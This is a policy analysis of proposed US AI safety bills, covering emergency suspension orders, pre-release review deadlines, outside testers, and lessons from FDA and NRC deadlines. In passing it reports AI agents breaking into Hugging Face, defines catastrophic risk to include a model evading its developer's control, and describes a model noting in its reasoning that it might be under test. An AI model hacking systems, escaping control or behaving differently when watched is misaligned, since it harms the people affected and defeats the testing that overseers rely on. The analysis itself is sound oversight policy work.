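Deemed approval and fixed access periods also put different pressures on officials. Under deemed approval, a reviewer who has not finished testing can refuse the application, or reject it as incomplete, to avoid letting an untested model through. The deadline can therefore lead to refusals as well as approvals, so a developer may prefer to grant more time. A tester under an access period has no power to refuse and does not need it.

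Deemed approval can also make a release hard to challenge in court. When Verizon's competitors challenged the deemed approval of its request, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Sprint Nextel v. FCC* (2007) that it had nothing to review, because Congress, not the Commission, had granted the request. Courts likewise could not review electricity rates that took effect when energy regulators deadlocked, until Congress changed the law in 2018 to allow such challenges. An AI bill with deemed approval would need a similar clause to let rivals or the public contest a release that no official had decided to allow.

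## Emergency orders in place of prior approval

The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period. A developer could release a model as soon as it finished training, as long as it had published a report on the model by then. Large developers would have to register every year and pay a fee, but officials could not reject a registration. The government could stop a model only through an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the refusal power in S.5616, this power would not depend on a notice from the developer, and it would continue after the model went on sale.

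Obernolte and Trahan built the Act from an earlier discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Another House bill introduced the same week also includes emergency authority, although Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the Act's provision unique. That bill, the AI Kill Switch Act by Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

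### What the Secretary must find

The July text of the Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a CBRN or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- by committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
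- by evading the control of its developer or user

Thousands of small frauds totaling $1 billion would not count, because no single incident would be large enough. Information that anyone can find elsewhere would not count either, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer therefore could not defend its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same dangerous advice.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than the usual sense of a disaster that is days away. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that is present now even if the harm could be months off. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would pose such a risk as soon as the amateur could use it, even if nobody was planning an attack. On this reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any model that met the definition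 of catastrophic risk. A judge might resist this reading because courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "imminent" would have almost none.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such dangers, a technical assessment using them must accompany the finding. A department that had published no methods would not have to prepare an assessment, which gives it an incentive not to publish any. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the rest of the Act, but does not need that official's agreement.

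The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to periods when specified safeguards are missing, so an order does not have to take a model off the market. An order can also cover development and internal use, so it can apply to a model that has never left the company. To issue an order after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the Secretary would have had to show that the same agents could foreseeably do something much worse, because hacking one company probably does not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion. With that evidence, the Secretary could have barred OpenAI from running the agents with internet access without restricting ChatGPT.

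An order would still apply to a suspended model that had been renamed or adjusted. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned and merged versions, and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone who had independently downloaded published weights could keep running them.

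### The calendar of an order

The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger and no technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Act sets no minimum length for this stage, so a day might be enough. If the danger is too urgent even for that, the Secretary can skip the stage by explaining why in writing, but must promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

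The provisional order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer (day 0 in the table). The developer can apply for an expedited hearing until day 10, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order lapses on day 45, or seven days after the ruling if that is sooner. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, but cannot do so until after the ruling or, if the developer did not request a hearing, until the application period ends.

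The table assumes that the Secretary uses all 30 days and, in the last row, issues the final order on the first day possible.

| Event | Developer applies on day 2 | Developer applies on day 10 | Developer does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling due | Day 32 | Day 40 | None |
| Period for issuing a final order | Days 32–38 | Days 40–44 | Days 11–44 |
| Provisional order lapses without a final order | Day 39 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
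| Final order lapses unless renewed | Day 122 | Day 130 | Day 101 |

If the Secretary missed these deadlines and the provisional order lapsed, the developer could resume. The Secretary could no longer issue a final order, which requires a provisional order in force, and could issue another provisional order against the same conduct only if the facts were materially different. Under S.5616, by contrast, an official who took longer than 90 days could probably still have prohibited the model.

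A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts. If the Secretary issued the final order on day 40, three renewals could keep the restrictions in place until day 400.

The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order early. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a request, so a developer that applied on day 20 would be due an answer by day 34. The Secretary must lift the order, in whole or in part, once the developer has met the conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. However, the Act provides no consequence for a late answer, and the Secretary can summarily reject repeat requests that contain nothing new.

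At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the burden of justifying the order, but the burden may be lighter than that sounds. The rules for suspending companies from federal contracts use the same phrase, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer, but the developer is entitled to all the information on which the Secretary relied. That provision has no exception for classified material, so a Secretary who acted on secret intelligence would have to disclose it or defend the order without it.

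### Getting to court

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the developer might never get a judge to decide whether the suspension was justified.

After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have exclusive jurisdiction. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days and handle the case as quickly as possible. Either side would then have 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court there.

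Filing a suit would not suspend the order, and the developer would have trouble getting a judge to suspend it. Ordinarily a judge can suspend an agency's decision if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. The Act lets the judge suspend a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, the same question the lawsuit itself would decide. A developer that sued on day 40 would have a schedule for the case by day 50 and might get a decision before the order lapsed on day 130.

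A developer that ignored an order would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, so keeping a model running for the 45 days of a provisional order could cost $450 million. Willful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years. In a suit over penalties, the developer could not argue that a final order had been invalid from the start.

### The exclusivity clause

Emergency orders would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other federal action taken for that reason. The clause covers actions that merely have the effect of limiting a model, so it might apply to informal pressure. If White House officials persuaded a company to hold back a model they thought could cause a catastrophe, the company might have a legal claim, though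 it would probably prefer not to sue.

Because the clause depends on the official's reason for acting, the government could still act against a model on unrelated grounds, such as deceiving consumers. Officials with a minor concern might have more legal tools than officials who feared a disaster. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the clause would also prevent Homeland Security from using its Kill Switch Act power against an imminent catastrophe, because that act does not expressly refer to the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act.

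The July text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit category includes any requirement of approval before release, so a state could not license models. The list omits emergency shutdown orders, so a state might still be able to authorize its own.

### Private assessors and the duty to refer

Under the Act, the Secretary would rely mainly on independent verification organizations (IVOs) to learn whether the largest developers' models were dangerous. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO, which would report at least every six months. The developer could release a new model without waiting for the next report.

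IVOs would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate "to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For example, if a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. An equally dangerous model with only $5 billion in expected benefits would fail.

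This standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits already outweigh the risks, it also makes no difference whether a cheap additional safeguard would reduce the risk further. The Act has no method for weighing deaths against commercial benefits, although the Under Secretary could supply one in the rules for assessments.

An IVO must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that it fails the standard "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The first model in the example meets the standard because its benefits outweigh its risks, so the IVO would have no duty to refer it, however close the catastrophe. The Secretary could still suspend that model, since the test for emergency orders does not include benefits. A model that failed the standard without posing an imminent risk would stay on the market. Its developer would have 14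 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to the recommendations, but would not have to follow them.

The Secretary would have no duty to act on a referral. Smaller developers would not have an IVO, so for them officials would depend largely on incident reports. Every frontier developer must file a report within 72 hours of learning about a theft of weights, a loss of control or a similar event. The reports go to the Under Secretary, who must review them but need not pass them on. The Act gives neither official subpoena power or the right to demand a model for testing.

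The referral duty would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs, and each of the largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when an available one was first licensed. If the first license came nine months after enactment, referrals might not begin for another year. The Secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day, but would have little evidence to support them.

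### Corrective orders and the SAFE AI Act

The July text provides nothing between an IVO's recommendation, which the developer may decline to follow, and an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe. Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which would require a developer to fix a problem. Her office released a new section-by-section summary on November 19, with the bill text to follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

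Corrective orders would add little unless the government could issue them on weaker evidence than a suspension requires. The Secretary can already issue an emergency order that lasts only until the developer adds a particular safeguard. If a corrective order also required proof of an imminent catastrophe, it would largely duplicate that power. If the government had to show only that a model failed the benefit-against-risk standard, the IVOs' reports would matter much more, and developers would have more reason to dispute them.

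The SAFE AI Act outline, published on the same day, has an emergency power with a different trigger. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That phrase has no casualty figure, so it could cover a danger to 20 people that fell below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But "immediate" may be harder to prove than "present or impending", because a capability that someone might misuse next year is a present risk but hardly an immediate danger.

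Under the sponsors' plan, the government would have to justify an emergency order, but developers would also have to demonstrate their ordinary precautions before any emergency arose. Maloy said companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, with outsiders checking the work. The sponsors promised due process without describing it in their announcement. Its timing would largely determine how quickly an order could take effect, since a hearing beforehand would give the developer more protection but leave a dangerous model running for longer. States could adopt stronger rules, so in principle a state could restrict a model that federal officials had left alone.

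### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog summary of that story, describes a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's. But the government would have to convince a federal judge to halt a model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter.

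| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | CBRN or cyber weapons, unsupervised attacks or serious crimes, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who stops the model | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| Outside assessors | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce |
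| Deadline for reporting an imminent danger | 72 hours after the assessor identifies it | 72 hours after the assessment ends |

Anthropic's draft lists fewer dangers and apparently would not let the government stop a model for helping to make a nerve agent. The two reporting deadlines also differ, despite using the same figure. If an assessment takes 60 days and the assessor finds an imminent danger on day 10, the FRONTIER Act would require the assessor to tell the Secretary by day 13. Under Anthropic's draft, the report might not be due until day 63, although a responsible assessor would presumably send it sooner.

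Going to a judge need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and without hearing the other side if the harm cannot wait. These orders ordinarily last up to 14 days, and a judge can extend them for up to another 14. The more important difference is whether the model stays available in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act would take a model offline as soon as officials served the order, and the developer might wait weeks to reach a court, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the model available until the government had persuaded the judge.

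A court reviewing the Secretary's order would apply the deferential arbitrary-and-capricious standard, whereas a judge deciding whether to halt a model in the first place would have to be convinced that the danger was real. The government could therefore lose before that judge with evidence strong enough to defend an order by the Secretary.

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company known for promoting safety that suddenly had to defend itself. Hashim (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calling the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguing that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He also feared that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later.

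Hashim claims that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. No federal statute now provides a procedure for blocking an AI model, but the government has broad emergency and export-control powers that it might try to use. A law that allowed the government to block a model "only if" the government met a strict test could take those powers away. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause has the same drawback, but the act would give the Secretary a fast replacement for those powers, while Anthropic's draft would require officials to sue.

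Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June. A court requirement is also easy to justify, since it would keep a single official from shutting down a company's product. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

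### The Senate talks

The Senate negotiations between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune also dealt with whether officials or judges should decide. According to Stan, who relayed a Reuters report from September, the senators were considering letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. This approach is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's draft, because the government would act first and the company would have to sue.

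The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Reuters relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, and no text was public. The aides also described a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Even if officials never blocked a model, a court could hold a developer responsible for ignoring that duty, depending on who had the right to sue.

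The main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them. Cruz described the talks more narrowly, as being about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A power limited to those threats would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which had made the talks more urgent. The negotiations had stalled by the end of September.

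### Whether emergency powers come too late

An emergency order is useful only if officials learn of a danger while they can still prevent the harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public report on a new model may appear on the day of release. If a developer published the model's weights that morning, an order issued that afternoon would come too late to stop their spread.

The Act partly addresses this objection for the biggest companies. Their IVOs would have access to internal records and to information about models in development, and the Secretary could restrict a model before its release. Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But a developer could finish a model just after one summary and release it before the next.

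The threshold may also be too high, a problem Congress has run into with drug distributors. The Drug Enforcement Administration can immediately suspend distributors that pose an imminent danger to public health or safety. In 2016 Congress defined that danger as a substantial likelihood of an *immediate* threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. John Mulrooney, the agency's chief administrative law judge, later argued that the change had made it nearly impossible to immediately suspend a distributor or manufacturer, since its pills usually pass through several hands before they harm anyone. A model that helps someone plan an attack presents a similar difficulty, because months may pass between the help and the attack.

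This comparison is a stronger argument against the SAFE outline's "immediate danger" standard and the strict test in Anthropic's draft than against the FRONTIER Act, which defines imminence more broadly. The FRONTIER Act has a different weakness: it depends on the Secretary to act, so an administration that disliked regulation could ignore every referral. Under a licensing law, the same administration would have to grant approvals and take responsibility for them.

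The argument for emergency orders is that most models are not dangerous, and prior review delays them all. Suppose developers release 40 covered models in a year and one is dangerous. A 30-day review of each would add 1,200 days of waiting, 1,170 of them for safe models. Emergency orders would delay only the dangerous one, if officials noticed it in time. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte presented the Act as a way to keep up with the technology "without undermining American innovation". His cosponsor Scott Franklin (R-Fla.) stressed that it would focus on only a handful of companies.

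An emergency order works only if the developer can carry it out. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam (D-Va.), a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on keeping models contained and pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment rules would apply before anyone had found a danger, so they would help when an emergency order arrives too late.

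## Whether the deadlines are too long or too short

Supporters of emergency orders and opponents of any pre-release review both assume that delaying safe models does substantial harm. The opponents argue that developers now replace their models so quickly that a model would be superseded before its review ended, that each week of delay deprives customers of something useful, and that developers abroad, especially in China, would not wait.

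Some people who worry about AI safety make the opposite complaint, that even 90 days is too short to find out what a frontier model can do. A review might be both too slow for the market and too short for testers, in which case no deadline would satisfy both sides.

### Release intervals and the queue

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, seven months after Gemini 2.5 (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*). A 90-day review that began when Gemini 2.5 was released would have ended about four months before Gemini 3 came out.

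Google sped up its releases in 2026, starting with its small models. It released four Gemini Flash models, the smallest in the family, in 106 days, the last two only three weeks apart, while its flagship Pro model was repeatedly delayed (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). According to 9to5Google, the company was aiming at "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence". It released models even faster in the autumn. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

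The average number of models under review at once is the number submitted per week times the number of weeks each review takes. Four models in seven weeks is 0.57 a week, and 90 days is about 12.9 weeks, so reviewers would have about seven of this developer's models at once. The table gives the figure for the review periods in the proposals, assuming that every release needs its own review and that reviewers take the full period.

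| Google's pace | 21 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model in seven months (2025) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Four Flash models in 106 days (summer 2026) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Four models in seven weeks (autumn 2026) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

The last row is probably a little high. If the seven weeks ran from the first release to the fourth, they contained only three intervals, which lowers the figure for a 90-day review to 5.5. Seven weeks is also a short period for projecting a pace.

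So a 90-day review would now take longer than the release cycle, and a 21-day review would take slightly longer. This matters less than it seems because a review delays each model without necessarily reducing the number released. If the reviewers could handle seven models at a time, Google could still release four every seven weeks, each three months late. Its customers would always be using a model about seven versions behind. In practice, the company would probably skip some versions and submit only those worth the wait, which would shorten the queue.

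The number of models to review also depends on how a bill treats altered models, which S.5616 leaves open. A threshold of 10^26 operations might exclude some of Google's Flash models because they are small. That would reduce the reviewers' workload, but Google said that Gemini 3.8 Flash equaled larger models from rival companies on some benchmarks, so unreviewed models could be as capable as some reviewed ones.

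### What waiting costs

In June 2026, two of the most capable American models were offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, which was close to a test of the cost of delay. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the episode and reaches the conclusion in its title. But withdrawing a model costs more than delaying one. Customers who had built products on the two models lost something they were using, while customers waiting for an unreleased model still have the previous one. The June shutdown is therefore a better guide to the cost of an emergency order, or of S.5061's requirement that a late company withdraw its model, than to the cost of a review.

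Customers lose more from a review delay when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one. They lose very little by waiting three months for a minor update, but could lose a great deal by waiting that long for a model that can do a new kind of work. Such a model is also the most likely to have new dangers, so officials have the strongest reason to examine it. Drafters therefore cannot reduce the harm from delays much by exempting the releases that customers want most.

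Waiting can also reduce safety. A developer may have a new model that resists misuse better than the one on sale, or that could help repair damage an earlier model is causing. Waiting is also harder on a startup than on a company like Google. A startup whose only product is under review has nothing to sell, while Google can keep selling its older models. A fixed fee for each day of delay would at least be the same for both companies.

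### Whether Chinese developers would wait

Supporters of light regulation usually treat competition with China as the decisive argument. Most Republicans at Senator Hawley's September hearing stressed it, and it was part of Altman's case in 2025. Chinese companies trail the American leaders by months, and several publish their model weights. American deadlines do not bind them outside the United States.

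Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one. A 90-day review would cut the lead that customers see to three months, while a 21-day access period would leave more than five. If the gap were only three months, a 90-day review would eliminate that lead, and buyers in Brazil or Indonesia could get an equally good Chinese model on the day the American one was released.

Most of the bills, though, delay release, not development. Under S.5616, the developer could keep using its newest model internally throughout the review, including to build the next one. The United States would keep its lead in capabilities but lose part of its lead in commercial products. The lead in capabilities probably matters more for national security, at least until a foreign company earns enough from its extra sales to catch up in research.

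Chinese developers also learn from American releases. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. A company cannot easily distill an unreleased model, so delaying a release would also slow Chinese developers, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the review.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The rules mostly concern political content and exempt services that are not open to the public in China, so they would do little to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model for foreigners. But they weaken the claim that prior review is incompatible with rapid progress.

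Under S.5616, a Chinese company selling to American businesses would face the same 90-day review period as its rivals, but the government could not enforce the review against published weights. The argument about competition with China is therefore strongest against long reviews of models that compete with published Chinese ones, and much weaker against short reviews of models well ahead of anything in China. The Trump administration, which emphasizes the race with China more than most, still accepted a voluntary review period of up to 30 days in its own order.

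### How long testers have had

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much time outside testers get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its o3 model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

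METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task). It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart gave a similar caveat about limited time and resources for their joint test of o1 in December 2024.

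In a more telling case from 2026, the testers gave no formal assessment. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior, first got access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in late January, less than two weeks before its release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehavior, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time.

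Even the 21 days in S.5061 would have given Apollo more time than it had. Under a 45-day period, however, GPT-4 would have gone on sale before the tester reached two months, and only a 90-day review would have been long enough. One recollection about one model is weak evidence, and testers in 2026 have better tools than in 2023, but supporters of longer reviews have this kind of discovery in mind.

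The required time may also be growing. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in short periods, such as those that appear when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model keeps a memory between sessions. If a task takes a model three weeks, a tester can run a hundred copies in parallel and finish in 21 days, but cannot change the experiment and run it again in that time. annawang proposes a minimum wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) also treats frontier models as having exposed the limits of current testing systems.

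### The people who would do the testing

A longer review period helps only if there are staff to use it. For fiscal year 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. At an assumed $250,000 a year per employee, including overhead, that would pay for 40 people. AI companies pay their own researchers far more. If all 40 worked only on reviewing Google's models at the autumn pace, each of the seven models in the queue would have fewer than six people. The House discussion draft's implied budget for CAISI, which Fatima Faisal Khan put at about $100 million a year, would pay for ten times as many people, if the agency could hire them.

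The administration has since changed the agency's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A 45-day statutory period protects testers from an impatient developer but not from their own superiors. Nothing in a bill that sets only a maximum would prevent an official from asking staff to finish early so that a favored company could release its model sooner.

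### What deadlines did to drug reviewers

Nobody can yet observe how a statutory deadline affects reviewers of AI license applications. The nearest evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of review, and in return the agency commits to deciding most applications within a set time. The limit for standard drugs was originally 12 months and has been 10 since 1997. For priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, it is six months.

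Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study of the effects of FDA review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later got a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, or left the market for safety reasons. They found these problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

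The FDA disputed the data, saying its own records showed different approval times. Janet Woodcock, its director of drug evaluation, denied that the deadlines affected safety and said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready" (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). Carpenter acknowledged errors, including four or five missing warnings, but said the FDA had missed a number of warnings too. His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*.

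The association held after the corrections, but the corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, a handful of corrections was enough to lower the ratio from almost 5 to 3.

In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the deadlines' effects on timing and quality separately. The timing analysis covered 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month limit applied, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before the deadlines. The quality analysis covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 on. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times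 the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

Their explanation is that an agency feels the effects of a missed deadline sooner than those of a bad approval. A missed deadline is obvious the next day and can cost the agency fee money, whereas a bad approval may take years to come to light and does uncertain damage to the agency's reputation. They also suspect that the final stage, when reviewers settle the label warnings and the plan for managing risks, suffers most.

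Later researchers have disagreed. A team led by Nicholas Downing examined 222 drugs and biologics approved from 2001 through 2010 and found a safety event after approval for 32% of them, with significantly higher rates among near-deadline approvals (Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covered 219 drugs from an internal FDA database and found no link between review time windows and later warnings or withdrawals. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who co-wrote it, had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study, so he had a stake in the dispute, as did Carpenter. Downing's sample, unlike Schick's, included biologics, and almost half the events his team counted were FDA safety communications,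 which are less severe than a warning or a withdrawal.

Reviewers may rush even without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. The paper attributes this pattern to officials trying to finish pending work before the end of the year. The study could not measure what patients gained from getting the drugs sooner, so it does not show whether the rush did more harm than good.

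It seems safe to conclude that deadlines bunch decisions together. The evidence that bunched decisions are worse is suggestive but not conclusive.

Some of this carries over to AI, because a late review would be just as visible as at the FDA and a missed danger just as slow to appear. Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, the developer has to wait if the panel is late, so officials would face much the same pressure as drug reviewers. Under S.5616, by contrast, the developer could release its model once the 90 days ran out, so an official who was short of time could let the period expire instead of signing a hasty approval. The likely mistake is again a premature release, but one that no official had approved.

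The evidence under review also differs. A drug company submits results from years of clinical trials, and FDA reviewers check them. CAISI or the Energy Department would have to produce much of its evidence during the review, so a shorter review would mean fewer experiments as well as less time for reading. Schick and colleagues concluded that many of the drug safety problems they counted could not have been discerned from the data available at the time of review. If that is also true of AI models, spending more days on the same tests would reveal few additional problems, and the money would be better spent on new tests.

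The FDA got its deadlines and its funding at the same time. It planned to spend $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, about half of it from industry fees. It receives between 100 and 150 new drug applications a year, so that is roughly $5 million per application. The true figure is lower because the budget also paid for other review work, but $10 million would still have paid for only a few drug reviews. If Congress copied the deadline without the fees, it would be imposing conditions that the FDA never had to work under.

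### The 18-month limit on reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a more recent case. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a new reactor (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The agency applied the limit to its schedules from May 23, but only up to the final safety evaluation, so later steps can fall outside the 18 months.

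The first results look good for the deadline. On November 9, 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant that would power a Dow chemical site in Texas (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*). It was the agency's third permit for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026). The agency says a typical construction permit takes 36 months, and the reactor's designer, X-energy, initially expected 30, according to Utility Dive.

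Dow's subsidiary had applied in March 2025, about 20 months before the permit. The agency's target of November 2026 implies that the 18 months began in May, two months after the application. As with S.5616's rule about acceptance, the legal review period was shorter than the applicant's actual wait.

Preparation explains part of the speed. X-energy credited the quality of its application and its discussions with the agency, which began in 2018, about seven years before the 18-month review. That review was also smaller than the old 36-month one. POWER reported that the agency prepared a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement and finished it in under 12 months.

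TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming is weaker evidence. The company applied in March 2024, more than a year before the order, and the NRC accepted the application two months later with a target of August 2026, according to C3 News Magazine. The permit came on March 4, 2026 (NRC (2026)), five months early. The order may have helped, but the review was already well under way. For operating reactors, the NRC has cut its estimates of review time by about 40% and of staff hours by about 35%. These are the NRC's own figures, and they don't measure the quality of the reviews.

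Nobody can yet judge the quality of reviews done under the new limit, because no reactor that got its permit under it has run. Kemmerer still needs an operating license and is unlikely to produce electricity before 2031. The chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe" and that staff could take longer if necessary (Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Woodcock gave almost the same assurance about drugs in 2008. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's orders had compromised the agency's independence, partly by requiring it to submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this and said the agency still made its own decisions.

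The comparison with AI fails on the point that matters most for safety, which is when the risk begins. A construction permit only lets a company start building, so reviewers who missed something have years to find it, and a second decision to make, before anyone loads fuel. A developer that publishes its model's weights creates the whole risk on the day of release. At its autumn pace, Google would also release about 45 models in the time the NRC allows itself for one reactor.

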